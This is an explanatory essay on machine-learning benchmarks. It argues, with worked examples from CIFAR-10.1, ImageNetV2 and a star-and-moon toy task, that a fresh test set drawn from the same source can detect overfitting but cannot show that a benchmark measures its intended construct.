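# Why a fresh test set from the same source cannot show that a benchmark measures what it claims to measure

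## Two ways a benchmark score can mislead

A benchmark is a standard test for comparing machine-learning models, made up of examples with agreed answers and a scoring rule. In ImageNet, long the central benchmark of computer vision, a model has to sort photographs into 1,000 classes. In GSM8K, a benchmark for language models, it has to solve grade-school arithmetic word problems. People use these scores to judge abilities that go beyond the particular photographs or problems. They read a high score on ImageNet as a sign that a model can recognize objects, and a high score on GSM8K as a sign that it can reason mathematically.

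A benchmark's *construct* is the ability or property its makers want it to measure. The term comes from psychological testing, which deals with things like intelligence and anxiety that nobody can measure directly.

A benchmark score can mislead in two ways. It may depend on the particular examples in the test, so that it would fall on new examples of the same kind. Or it may hold up on new examples and still not reflect what the benchmark claims to measure. Researchers can look for the first problem by repeating the procedure that produced the benchmark and testing the models again, as they did with CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, rebuilt versions of two image benchmarks. Repeating the procedure tends to reproduce the second problem.

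### Training sets, test sets and distributions

A model learns its decision rule from a *training set*, a collection of examples with answers, and gets its score from a *test set* of further examples. The two sets are separate because a model with enough capacity can memorize the training answers and learn nothing else. Benchmark makers usually collect one large pool of examples and split it at random, so both sets come from the same *distribution*, meaning all the examples their procedure could have produced and the probability of each. The *data-generating process* is everything that produces the examples and their labels, including the source material, search queries, annotator instructions, filters and grading rule. Examples are *independent and identically distributed*, or i.i.d., when they all come from one distribution and none of them affects which others appear.

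Suppose a driving-theory exam and its practice booklets both draw their questions at random from one large bank of multiple-choice questions. The bank is the distribution, the booklets are the training set and the exam paper is the test set. One learner has seen the exam paper in advance, and will do well on it but worse on a fresh draw from the bank. Another has noticed that the correct answer in the bank is nearly always the longest, and will do well on the exam and on every fresh draw without knowing much about driving.

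The statistics behind a test score are simple. For a model f and n test examples, each an input xᵢ with its answer yᵢ, the *empirical error* is

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where the metric ℓ is, in the plainest case, 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. What researchers want to know is the *expected error*, or true error, R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], the average over the whole distribution. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025, revised 2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, give three conditions that together justify the step from one to the other: the test data are independent of the models, they are an i.i.d. sample, and there are enough of them. Size is usually the easy part. If a model's true error is 10 percent, a random test set of 10,000 examples will give an empirical error within about 0.6 percentage points of it 19 times out of 20.

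### A score that does not hold on new examples

Ordinary research practice weakens the independence condition. The simplest way to break it is to let test data leak into the training set. *Are We Learning Yet?* (Liao, Taori and colleagues, 2021), a review of 107 papers on flaws in machine-learning evaluation, describes such a leak in CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small photographs. Ten percent of its test images had duplicates in the training set, and performance fell by as much as 14 percent in relative terms once researchers removed the duplicates.

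Reusing a test set can mislead more subtly. Suppose nobody trains on the test set, but hundreds of teams try out variants of a model, keep the one with the best test score, and publish it for others to build on. Each choice favors variants that happen to suit those few thousand examples, so the score can gradually rise above what the same model would get on other examples. This is called *adaptive overfitting*. In the driving school, it would be like a learner resitting the same paper forty times, hearing only the total mark, and adjusting a few answers each time.

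The natural check is to test the models on new examples that nobody used to choose a model. In a *test-set replication*, researchers create these examples by repeating the original data-generating process as closely as they can, then run the existing models on them.

### A score that holds and still misleads

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small neural network to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures that followed this pattern, but did no better than random guessing on pictures that broke it, because it had learned to classify by location. At least three rules would have passed the first test: classifying by shape, by location, or by the number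 of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Geirhos and colleagues point out that we cannot distinguish these rules from test results if the test and training pictures are drawn independently from the same distribution. There is a short general proof of this.

The layout of the stars and moons is an *artifact*, a regularity that the data-generating process introduces and that predicts the label but isn't part of the construct. The network's rule is a *shortcut*, a decision rule that scores well by using an artifact instead of the intended features. An artifact is in the data whether or not a particular model learns a shortcut that uses it.

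Liao and colleagues describe a real case in which image classifiers were supposed to detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Most of the positive training images showed a chest drain, which is a treatment for the condition, and the classifiers had learned to detect the drain. When the images with drains were filtered out, performance fell by more than 20 percent on clinically relevant subsets of the data. New X-rays from the same archive would also have shown drains, but doctors most need the classifiers to flag untreated patients, who don't have them.

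A score can also mislead when no shortcut is involved. Benchmarks need a *labeling convention*, a written or implicit rule that decides which of several defensible answers counts as correct. ImageNet allows one label per photograph, although about 20 percent of its images have several plausible labels, according to an estimate that Freiesleben and Zezulka cite. A model can therefore lose points for correctly naming another object in the picture, or gain points by learning the annotators' habits without getting any better at recognizing objects.

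All of these are *construct-level failures*, meaning that the score departs from the construct even without statistical error, so an infinite test set would not help. The American Educational Research Association's *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014) describes two general forms. A test may cover too little of its construct, like a reading test with too narrow a range of passages. It may also measure something outside the construct, such as the reader's prior familiarity with the passages' subjects.

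### From the score to the claim

It takes several steps to get from "this model got 90 percent" to "this model can recognize objects", and each step needs its own support. Freiesleben and Zezulka set out these steps as a chain, adapting the work of Michael Kane, a theorist of educational testing.

| Step | Conclusion | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization | The model's error on the test set is close to its expected error on new data from the same process | The test data are independent of the model, i.i.d. and numerous enough |
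| Extrapolation | Its error on this benchmark carries over to other relevant benchmarks | Performance is stable across related problems and distributions; scores on one metric are informative about scores on others |
| Conceptualization | Its error across benchmarks carries over to the task itself | The benchmark's problem describes the task; the data represent the task's classes; the metric reflects success at the task |

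The conditions are sufficient but not always necessary. For example, some dependence between models and test data is tolerable if wider error bounds are acceptable. Claims about how predictable something is in principle, and decisions based on the score, require further steps.

For ImageNet, Freiesleben and Zezulka find generalization well supported, though some worry about reuse remains. Extrapolation is less well supported because absolute scores drop sharply under even small changes to the data. The ranking of models mostly survives, so they would limit the claim to rankings. The more similar the data collection behind two benchmarks, the weaker their agreement is as evidence that they measure the construct, because they may agree only because both contain the same artifact.

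Conceptualization depends mostly on argument about what the task is, so more data of the same kind does little to improve it. The official ImageNet metric counts an answer as correct if the right label is anywhere among the model's five guesses. For a photograph labeled "miniature schnauzer", the guesses "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan" count as correct. If the dog is sitting in a street, a model that guesses "standard schnauzer", "giant schnauzer" and "street sign", but never the exact breed, is marked wrong. A larger sample could not show whether this is a fair measure of success at classifying images.

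A replication addresses the first step, generalization, and mainly tests one condition of it, that the test data and models are independent. It can also provide a little evidence about extrapolation by accident, since no one repeats a collection process exactly and the new set may be a slightly different benchmark. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore discuss the rebuilt ImageNet under both generalization and extrapolation. A replication provides no evidence about conceptualization, because it is meant to keep the same classes, labeling convention and metric.

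Liao and colleagues draw a similar but coarser distinction. They separate a *learning problem*, which is a dataset and a metric, from a *task*, which is stated in words or formally, without reference to any dataset. They class faults within one learning problem, including overfitting from test-set reuse, as problems of *internal validity*, and mismatches between a learning problem and the task it stands for as problems of *external validity*. These mismatches are usually set when the dataset is created, so all later work on the benchmark inherits them. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) distinguishes the reliability of a mathematics benchmark, which leaked questions and annotators' mistakes can damage, from whether the system can do mathematics.

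### What the word "valid" applies to

Cronbach and Meehl (1955) gave the classic statement of construct validity, a term introduced earlier by a committee on psychological test standards. Measurement theorists have since disagreed about what validity is a property of. *The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) assigns validity to the test, which is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. The *Standards* instead assign validity to an interpretation of the scores for a given use, and treat it as a mistake to speak of "the validity of the test" without saying which interpretation is meant.

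*Validity Semantics in Educational and Psychological Assessment* (Hathcoat, 2013) explains that on Borsboom's view, validity is a yes-or-no fact that may hold even if nobody has evidence for it, whereas on the view that interpretations are what is valid, validity comes in degrees and rises or falls with the evidence. The two views are compatible at one point, because someone who holds the second can take "differences in the attribute cause differences in the score" as the interpretation to examine. The choice between them makes little difference to what a replication can show, since a faithful copy of a test that measures the wrong thing also measures the wrong thing.

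*Construct validity* here means the degree to which evidence supports reading a benchmark score as a measure of its construct. This definition follows the *Standards*, and it suits benchmarks because people base many different claims on one score. For example, in *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) judge GSM8K generally valid as a measure of performance on grade-school mathematics questions, but are more hesitant about treating the score as a measure of logical reasoning.

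### How often anyone checks

That judgment comes from a review in which 29 specialists read and coded 445 language-model benchmarks published at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of the articles that introduced the benchmarks, 78.2 percent defined what the benchmark was meant to measure, but 47.8 percent of those definitions were contested, so about 59 percent of the articles had a contested definition or none. Only 53.4 percent offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

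The 53.4 percent is, if anything, too high, because Bean and colleagues counted it as evidence even when authors merely suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. The coding was also somewhat rough. Most articles had one main reviewer, and agreement on the 46 that were read twice was moderate (a kappa of 0.524, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The sample may omit benchmarks that companies release without peer review. Still, no plausible correction to these figures would show that benchmark makers routinely check validity. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) goes further and concludes that the lack of validity, or of evidence for it, leaves many benchmarks "largely useless". This conflates lacking validity with lacking evidence for it. A benchmark whose makers never examined its validity may measure its construct quite well, but nobody is in a position to say so.

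In an earlier critique, *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) examined how ImageNet and GLUE, a suite of English-language tasks, had come to stand for "general" vision and language understanding. GLUE's makers started with 30 proposals from an informal survey of colleagues, then filtered them largely on practical grounds such as licensing and file formats. In a 2011 version of ImageNet, 45 percent of the images came from the United States and about 1 percent each from China and India. Raji and colleagues conclude that no dataset could measure general ability of this kind, and that adding more data would not help. Their evidence about how the tasks and images were chosen does not fully support that conclusion, since a haphazard choice does not rule out a better one. It does show how little the makers had done to connect the contents of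 either benchmark with the ability people infer from its scores. There was also no standard way to check that connection afterwards. Raji and colleagues quote two researchers on language benchmarks, Samuel Bowman and George Dahl, who in 2021 knew of "no simple test" that would determine whether a benchmark validly measures a model's ability.

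## How a test set is replicated and what the result rules out

Bowman and Dahl's remark was about validity. It is easier to check, with a test-set replication, whether a score depends on the particular examples in a test. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2018) introduced CIFAR-10.1, a replication of the test set for CIFAR-10, which is a benchmark of 60,000 very small photographs in ten classes such as airplane, cat and truck. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) added ImageNetV2.

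### Collecting the new examples

Replicating a test set starts with its original source. CIFAR-10's images came from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million 32-by-32-pixel images. Its makers had entered about 75,000 nouns into search engines and filed the results under each noun. CIFAR-10 had not used all the images under any of these nouns, so Recht and colleagues could draw on the rest. They looked up the noun for every CIFAR-10 image and kept the 25 most common nouns in each class, which together cover more than 95 percent of the benchmark. The mix of nouns matters because some classes have unexpected contents. The most common noun in the airplane class is "stealth bomber", so a new set full of airliners would have been a different test.

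CIFAR-10's makers had paid students to pick out suitable images and had then checked the students' choices. In the replication, one author took the student's role, following the original instruction sheet and looking through the existing CIFAR-10 images for each noun before choosing new ones. A second author checked the choices. From about 9,000 candidates they drew roughly 2,000 images, with the nouns in the original proportions, and removed near-duplicates of CIFAR-10 images. They ran no classifier on the images until the set was finished, so that the models they wanted to test would not influence which images they chose.

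ImageNet was harder to copy. Recht and colleagues chose to replicate its validation set, the 50,000 labeled images on which most papers report their scores. Almost all of these images come from the photo-sharing site Flickr, so the researchers searched Flickr for the synonyms that WordNet, a database of English words, lists for each class. They searched the year starting July 11, 2012, the day after the final release of the benchmark's 2012 version, because ImageNet's makers might already have taken most of the good pictures from the period they drew on. They added a second year for classes that had too few images. They also sorted the results by upload date, since Flickr's "relevance" ranking might rely on a model trained on ImageNet.

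The searches produced 208,145 candidates, many of them useless. Like ImageNet's makers, Recht and colleagues hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each worker saw a grid of 48 images and the definition of a class, and ticked every image that contained an object of that class. At least ten workers judged each image, and the share who ticked it is its *selection frequency*. Pictures of African elephants usually scored between 0.8 and 1, but pictures of metal nails scored much lower because workers often took "nail" to mean fingernail.

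ImageNet's makers kept images that enough workers agreed on, with a different cutoff for each class. Their publications do not give the cutoffs, and those cutoffs would mean little for a different crowd of workers in 2018. Recht and colleagues therefore mixed some original validation images into the grids so that the same workers judged old and new pictures. They sorted each class's original images into five bins by selection frequency, then drew ten new images per class in the same proportions. The resulting 10,000 images had an average selection frequency of 0.73, compared with 0.71 for the originals.

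Finally, the authors looked at every picture themselves and replaced those that were wrong or atypical, which took 33 rounds. At one point, about half of the great white shark pictures showed museum models or statues. Some of these decisions were subjective, but the review raised the accuracy of one standard network by about 4 points, so it cannot have made the new test harder.

### Three parts of a difference in scores

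The last step is to run many existing models on the new images. Recht and colleagues tested 34 models for CIFAR-10 and more than 60 for ImageNet. The models ranged from methods that predate deep learning to the best networks of 2018, and all of them were less accurate on the new images than on the original test set.

To find out why, they split the difference in scores into three parts. Let R̂ be a model's error on the original test set and R̂′ its error on the new one, and let R and R′ be its true errors under the original and the replicated process. Then

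R̂ − R̂′ = (R̂ − R) + (R − R′) + (R′ − R̂′).

The equation always holds because R and R′ cancel. The first bracket is the *adaptivity gap*, which grows when reuse of the test set makes the original error look too small. The second is the *distribution gap*, the change in true error caused by differences between the two processes. The third is the *sampling error* of the new test set, which Recht and colleagues call the generalization gap. Nobody had used the new images to choose a model, so ordinary statistics apply to the sampling error. With 10,000 images, it is at most about 1 percentage point in 95% of samples.

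A single model's scores cannot show how much of a drop comes from overfitting and how much from the distribution gap. ResNet-152, a widely used network, got 78.3 percent of the original ImageNet images right and 67.0 percent of the new ones. Sampling error explains at most about one point of that 11.3-point drop. The rest could be all overfitting, all distribution gap or any mixture, because nobody can observe R, the model's true error under the original process.

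Testing a series of models helps distinguish the two gaps because only the adaptivity gap should grow with repeated selection on the same test set. Later models follow more rounds of selection, so their adaptivity gaps should be larger. If overfitting explained much of the progress, later models would keep improving on the original images but improve less and less on the new ones. On a plot of new accuracy against original accuracy, the points would follow a line with a slope below 1, or level off in the extreme case.

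Recht and colleagues found no such diminishing returns. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, but the weaker CIFAR-10 models lost the most. The best one went from 98.4 to 95.5 percent, and the worst from 83.3 to 67.9. The fitted lines were

- CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7
- ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

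For each point that models gained on the original CIFAR-10 test, they gained about 1.7 points on the new one. Their ranking hardly changed, and none of the 34 models moved more than four places.

### How much the slopes show

A slope above 1 is weaker evidence against overfitting than it looks, because harder images alone can produce one. Recht and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which every image has a difficulty τ and every classifier a skill s. The classifier gets the image right with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If difficulty is normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², accuracy over the whole test set is

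Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)).

When only the average difficulty μ rises, the quantity inside Φ falls by the same amount for every classifier, but accuracy falls by far fewer percentage points for a classifier near 100 percent than for one at 85 percent. The line then has a slope above 1 among accurate classifiers even if none has overfitted, so a little overfitting could go undetected.

Applying the inverse of Φ to the published accuracies removes this effect. On that scale, the CIFAR-10 scores fall by an average of about 0.46 for the less accurate half of the 34 models and 0.49 for the more accurate half. The difference corresponds to roughly half a percentage point of accuracy for a good model. The result is still evidence against any large growth in overfitting, but most of the 1.69 comes from the ceiling at 100 percent.

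Overfitting could also have inflated every model's score on the original test set by about the same amount. Later models would then keep their full advantage on new images, and the overfitting would not affect the slope. Recht and colleagues acknowledge this and say that ruling it out probably requires a truly i.i.d. test set from the original collection effort. One of their follow-up experiments comes fairly close. They moved CIFAR-10's test images into the training set, held out a fifth of the training images in their place, and retrained three of the models. Accuracy should have dropped if the models' designs had been heavily tuned to the original test images, but it stayed level or rose slightly. A VGG network scored between 93.5 and 94.0 percent on the five possible held-out parts, compared with 93.6 on the usual test set and 84.9 on CIFAR-10.1. The check is imperfect because researchers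 also tune their designs to do well on the training images.

Other explanations also account for little of the drop. About 8 percent of CIFAR-10's original test images nearly duplicate a training image, which makes them easy, but for a typical network this explains only 0.6 points. Retuning a network's settings for the new test recovered half a point. On the images that models found hardest, nine graduate students scored on average 0.8 points higher on the new set than on the old. The experiment was small, but it gives no sign that the new images are harder for people. Networks that Recht and colleagues trained to tell old images from new ones were right at most 53.1 percent of the time, barely better than guessing, so whatever lowered the scores on CIFAR-10.1 is hard to detect.

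### Three versions of ImageNetV2

On ImageNet the researchers could say more about the cause, because they built three test sets from the same pool of Flickr candidates, changing only the rule for choosing among them. The accuracy changes in the table are averaged over models and count only each model's first guess.

| Version | Rule for choosing images | Average selection frequency | Change in accuracy from the original |
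|---|---|---|---|
| MatchedFrequency | Same distribution of selection frequencies as the original, class by class | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Threshold0.7 | At least 70 percent of workers ticked the image | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| TopImages | The ten most often ticked images in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

MatchedFrequency is the version people usually mean by ImageNetV2, and the 11 to 14 point drop refers to it. All three contain correctly labeled photographs from the same website, yet average accuracy differs by about 14 points between the hardest and the easiest. That is roughly the range covered by all the convolutional networks in the study that came after AlexNet, the network whose success in 2012 made deep learning popular. (Convolutional networks were the standard type of image classifier at the time.)

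Strictly speaking, these versions go beyond replication because they change the rule for selecting images. A pure resample (a second random draw from the original process) would keep that rule fixed, so it could not show how strongly scores depend on it. By changing the rule, Recht and colleagues found that ImageNet scores can change a lot with the level of agreement among annotators. They did not change the 1,000 classes, the convention of one label per photograph or the metric.

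Equal scores on the original and new test sets do not rule out overfitting, because easier images can cancel out an adaptivity gap of the same size. They show only that the adaptivity and distribution gaps roughly sum to zero. Models did slightly better on TopImages than on the original test set, so if it had been the only new one, a reader could easily have mistaken this result for proof that there was no overfitting.

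### A bias in the matching

MatchedFrequency, the most faithful version, was less faithful than it seemed. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) traced most of its accuracy drop to random noise in the selection frequencies.

Ten workers give only a rough estimate of the share of all workers who would tick an image. An image that half of all workers would tick gets seven or more ticks out of ten about one time in six. The Flickr pool contained many mediocre pictures, so a new image with seven ticks was quite likely a mediocre one that got more ticks than usual by chance. ImageNet's pictures had already passed a filter, so an old image with seven ticks was more likely a good one that got fewer than usual. By matching images with the same share of ticks, the researchers systematically paired better old images with worse new ones.

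Engstrom and colleagues calculate this exactly for a simplified case. They assume that true selection frequencies follow a Beta(α, β) distribution in the Flickr pool and a Beta(α + 1, β) distribution, which leans higher, in ImageNet. After matching on frequencies estimated from n workers, a share n/(n + α + β) of the new test set follows the ImageNet distribution, and the rest follows that of the unfiltered pool. With α = β = 2 and ten workers, the pool's distribution accounts for 4/14 of the new set, or 29 percent. This share falls as workers are added but never reaches zero.

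Recht and colleagues could not have noticed the problem from their averages of 0.73 for the new images and 0.71 for the original ones, because they had used the same judgments to choose the images and to check the choice. When Engstrom and colleagues collected fresh judgments from 40 workers per image, the order reversed, with averages of 85.2 percent for the original images and 80.7 percent for the new ones. Both averages were higher than before, probably because they screened their workers more strictly. The bias also appears in the original data. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with five workers per image instead of ten, the accuracy gap grew from 12 points to 14.

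They then estimated how accurate the models would be if the new images had the same true selection frequencies as the old. Reweighting the images by the new readings cut the average gap from 11.7 points to 5.7. Estimates from forty readings are still noisy, and a statistical model that allows for this noise reduced the gap to 3.6 points, give or take 1.5. Even this remaining gap may partly come from the procedure, because the original images satisfied both ImageNet's annotators and the replicators', while the new images satisfied only the replicators'. Engstrom and colleagues could not measure this effect, or determine how much of the rest was overfitting and how much was distribution gap.

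The correction greatly reduces how much overfitting could have lowered every model's accuracy equally, since only about 3.6 points of the drop remain for all causes together. But it also lowers the slope on ImageNet from 1.13, in their calculation, to 1.01, plus or minus 0.09, so a true slope of 0.92 would fit the data. Over the 26 points that separate AlexNet from the best model, that slope would mean that about 2 points of apparent progress did not carry over to new images. ImageNetV2 therefore rules out the possibility that years of progress were an illusion, but mild overfitting remains possible.

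### Test sets that the original process had already produced

Two other studies avoid most of the distribution gap because their extra test examples came from the original process. MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits from the 1990s, originally had 60,000 test images, but its makers released only 10,000 and the rest were lost. Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, reconstructed the missing 50,000 from the source archive. Error rates were slightly higher on these images, for example 1.08 percent instead of 0.82 for an early convolutional network, but the models ranked almost the same. Yadav and Bottou attribute the stable ranking to testing all models on the same images. Luck in the choice of images largely cancels out when models are compared, so a ranking stays reliable under reuse much longer than an absolute score does.

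The broadest evidence comes from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. Kaggle splits each test set at random into a public part, which determines the scores contestants see during the competition, and a private part, which determines the winner. A random split leaves no distribution gap, so a systematic difference between public and private scores points to overfitting, including the kind that affects all models equally. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues examined 120 competitions in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019) and found little overfitting, typically less than 1 point of accuracy even among the top entries. The exceptions mostly had a split that was not really random or a tiny test set, in one case with only 90 public examples. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) warns that contestants can easily overfit the public scores. Its examples are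 the competitions with the largest gaps, so they show that bad cases exist but not that they are common.

### What follows from a good result

Suppose models score the same on a replicated test set as on the original, within sampling error, and there is separate evidence that the new examples are no easier. Then reuse of the original test set has not inflated those models' scores by more than the margin of error, and their error rate on further examples from the replicated process will be close to the one just measured.

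If scores fall but the models stay in the same order, as happened with CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the second conclusion still holds at the lower accuracy. The first conclusion then applies only to comparisons between models. A model that clearly beats another on the original test will usually beat it on new examples too.

These conclusions apply only to examples from the same kind of source, with the same classes, labeling convention and metric, and only to models whose developers had no access to the new examples. Once developers start choosing models by their ImageNetV2 scores, they can overfit to that test set too.

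## Why a fresh sample cannot test what a benchmark measures

CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2 did not perfectly reproduce the distributions of the original test sets. If researchers could draw a new test set at random from exactly the same distribution as the old one, and make it as large as they liked, they could learn each model's true error on that distribution almost exactly. They would still learn nothing about whether the benchmark measures what it claims to measure.

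### Splitting the error in two

Call the old test set S and the distribution it came from D. Call the task that people make claims about T. For the claim that a model can recognize objects, T consists of the pictures on which people would expect it to do so, how often each kind comes up, the right answer for each, and a rule for scoring the answers. Write L_S, L_D and L_T for one model's error rate on each of the three. (L_S and L_D are new names for the empirical error R̂ and the true error R.) Then

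L_T − L_S = (L_D − L_S) + (L_T − L_D).

The left side is the difference between the model's error on the task, which is what the claim is about, and its published error rate. Part of this difference, L_D − L_S, comes from the particular examples in S, through luck or overfitting. The rest, L_T − L_D, is the *validity gap*, the difference between the model's error on the task and its true error on the benchmark's distribution.

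If we draw a fresh test set S′ of n examples from D, the model's error on S′ will be L_D on average, with a standard error of √(L_D(1 − L_D)/n). The difference between the new and old errors, L_S′ − L_S, estimates L_D − L_S, and we can make the estimate as precise as we like by increasing n. The three-part split for real replications needed an extra term for differences between the two processes, but here there are none. T doesn't appear in the calculation, so L_S′ has the same distribution whether the validity gap is zero or 50 points.

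Hardly anyone describes a task precisely enough for L_T to have a definite value. The phrase "object recognition" doesn't specify how many objects are partly hidden or whether a toy elephant counts as an elephant. This makes the validity gap vague too, and people can only make it precise by deciding what the task includes.

### Two worlds with the same benchmark

No statistic computed from a fresh sample can reveal the validity gap, whether it is the error rate, the pattern of mistakes or the agreement between models. To see why, imagine two worlds that have the same benchmark and the same models. In the fixed-layout world, people will use the star-and-moon classifier only on pictures arranged like those in the benchmark, so T is identical to D and the validity gap is zero for every model. In the free-layout world, people will use it on pictures where stars and moons can appear anywhere,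 so a model that classifies by location has a large gap.

Suppose someone invents a test for validity gaps. It takes any number of examples from D, runs any number of models on them, and either raises an alarm or doesn't. The probability of an alarm depends only on the models and on D, which are the same in both worlds. Therefore

P(alarm in the free-layout world) = P(alarm in the fixed-layout world).

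The left side is the test's *power*, its chance of detecting a real problem, and the right side is its *false-alarm rate*. If the inventor sets the false-alarm rate at the customary 5 percent, the test will detect a real gap only 5 percent of the time, however large the gap is. That is no better than raising an alarm at random 5 percent of the time. The replication also shouldn't change anyone's odds. A person who considers the fixed-layout world three times as likely as the other before the replication should still consider it three times as likely afterwards.

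Nothing in this argument depends on the number of examples or models, so more of either doesn't help. Stable rankings don't help either, because a ranking is one more statistic computed from D. When sixty models keep their order on new images, the differences between their true errors on D are real. Whether the order would hold on the task depends on their validity gaps. For two models f and g,

L_T(f) − L_T(g) = [L_D(f) − L_D(g)] + [gap(f) − gap(g)],

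so one model's lead carries over in full if both models have the same gap, even a large one. That is easier to satisfy than having no gap at all, but a fresh sample from D cannot test it.

Economists call this an *identification* problem. Lewbel (2018) explains in *The Identification Zoo* that data can identify an unknown quantity only if different values of it would produce different distributions of the data. Otherwise no estimator of the quantity is consistent, meaning that none converges on the right value as data accumulate. In a textbook example from 1915, the economist Philip Wright examined an apparent demand curve for pig iron that sloped upward, as if people bought more iron when the price rose. Wright pointed out that shifts in demand had actually traced out a supply curve. Each observation was a price and a quantity at which supply met demand, so more observations of the same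 sort would not have shown which curve they traced.

The term comes from a 1949 article by the economist Tjalling Koopmans, who separated identification from ordinary statistics by supposing that researchers already know the exact distribution of their observations. Anything they still cannot work out is an identification problem. Manski (2022), in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory*, concludes that more data of the same kind cannot solve such a problem, and that researchers need either stronger assumptions or a new sampling process that yields different kinds of data. A replication provides neither, and at best brings researchers closer to the complete knowledge of D that Koopmans assumed they already had.

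This argument holds only if the models are the same fixed programs in both worlds. Knowledge of how a model was built or what it was trained on comes from outside the sample, and it can be informative about the task.

### The stars and moons with numbers

In the task that Geirhos and colleagues built, an object's location always matched its label. Consider an invented version in which the location agrees with the label 95 percent of the time. Half of the pictures show stars and half show moons, and each test set contains 10,000 pictures. The claim at issue is that a model can tell the two shapes apart wherever they appear. Three models take the test:

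- Model A classifies by shape and is right 90 percent of the time, wherever the object is.
- Model B ignores shape and classifies by location alone.
- Model C also classifies by shape, but adaptive overfitting has raised its score on the old test set.

| Model | Old test set | Fresh sample from D | New pictures with random locations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (shape) | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| B (location) | 95% | 95% | 50% |
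| C (shape, tuned to the old test set) | 93% | 90% | 90% |

The replication reveals the tuning of model C. At 90 percent accuracy, a sample of 10,000 has a standard error of 0.3 points, so a drop of 3 points is ten standard errors, too large to be bad luck. Model B's score will be within about 0.4 points of 95 percent in 19 replications out of 20, and with a million pictures that margin would shrink to 0.04 points. Someone who saw only the first two columns of scores would reasonably conclude that B is the best of the three models, since it scores highest and its score holds up.

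Model C has errors of 7, 10 and 10 percent on S, D and T, so its published error is 3 points too low, entirely because of the old test set. Model B has errors of 5, 5 and 50 percent, so its published error is 45 points too low, all of it due to the validity gap.

The last column comes from a different data-generating process, in which a coin flip decides where each object goes and everything else stays the same. Location now carries no information about the label, so model B can only guess. The fresh sample from D is still useful, because C also scores 90 percent on it. Without that comparison, C's fall from 93 percent to 90 might look like a slight reliance on location.

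Animal researchers have had the same problem. Geirhos and colleagues retell a colleague's story about rats that seemed to navigate a maze by fine differences in color, which was surprising because rats see color poorly. The rats were smelling the paint, and once the experimenters controlled for smell, the ability disappeared. If they had repeated the experiment with new rats and fresh coats of the same paints, the rats would have succeeded again, and the experimenters would have wrongly concluded that rats have excellent color vision.

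### Reliability and validity

Psychologists distinguish validity from *reliability*, which is how consistent a test's scores are. They can estimate reliability with *parallel forms*, two versions of a test that have different questions but measure the same thing equally well. A replicated benchmark is an attempt at a parallel form, with models as the test-takers.

In classical test theory, an observed score x is the sum of a true score t and a random error e. When the same people take two parallel forms, their errors are independent, so t is all that the two scores have in common. The correlation between the forms is then

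reliability = Var(t) / Var(x),

the share of the variance in scores that comes from true scores. Large benchmarks do very well by this measure. If the true accuracies of a group of models have a standard deviation of 5 points and the sampling error is 0.3 points, the reliability is 25/(25 + 0.09), or 0.996.

The name "true score" is misleading, because it means the average a test-taker would get over endless repetitions of the same procedure, including anything the procedure gets consistently wrong. *Classical Test Theory and the Measurement of Reliability* warns that if the errors lean in one direction, this average will not be "Platonic Truth". Its example is sorting newly hatched chicks by sex. A sorter who misjudges a female chick can only call it male, so the errors don't cancel out however often the chick is judged. For a benchmark, the true score is the model's accuracy on D, which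 is 95 percent for Model B.

An artifact that appears in both the original test set and the fresh one raises the benchmark's reliability. Suppose the construct accounts for 49 percent of the variance in models' scores, an unrelated artifact for 50 percent, and random error for 1 percent. A faithful replica repeats the contributions of both the construct and the artifact, so the reliability is 0.99, but the scores' correlation with the construct is √0.49, or 0.7. If the artifact accounted for all 99 percent, the reliability would still be 0.99 and the correlation with the construct would be zero.

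Scores from two forms of a test are not enough to show that the forms are parallel. They provide three observable quantities, the variance of each set of scores and the covariance between the two sets. *Classical Test Theory and the Measurement of Reliability* counts ten unknowns behind these three, which are the variances of the true scores and errors and all the covariances among them. Test makers solve for these unknowns by assuming that the forms are parallel and that the errors are unrelated. With four or more forms, they can test whether one common factor explains all the scores, but that factor could still be an artifact.

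Reliability does limit validity from above. Petersen (2024), in *Validity*, gives the standard result that the correlation between two measures can be at most the square root of the product of their reliabilities. It follows from a formula that the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of x × reliability of y).

The true correlation and the reliability of the criterion y, the outside measure the scores are compared with, are both at most 1. A score's correlation with any criterion is therefore at most the square root of the score's reliability, provided that the two don't share random errors. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) calculates this limit for a personality questionnaire with a reliability of 0.40, which could correlate at most 0.63 with a perfectly measured criterion. Petersen explains the limit by saying that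 a measure should not correlate more strongly with another variable than with itself, which is slightly too strict. The questionnaire correlates only 0.40 with its own retest because the retest has random errors too, but it could correlate up to 0.63 with a criterion that has none.

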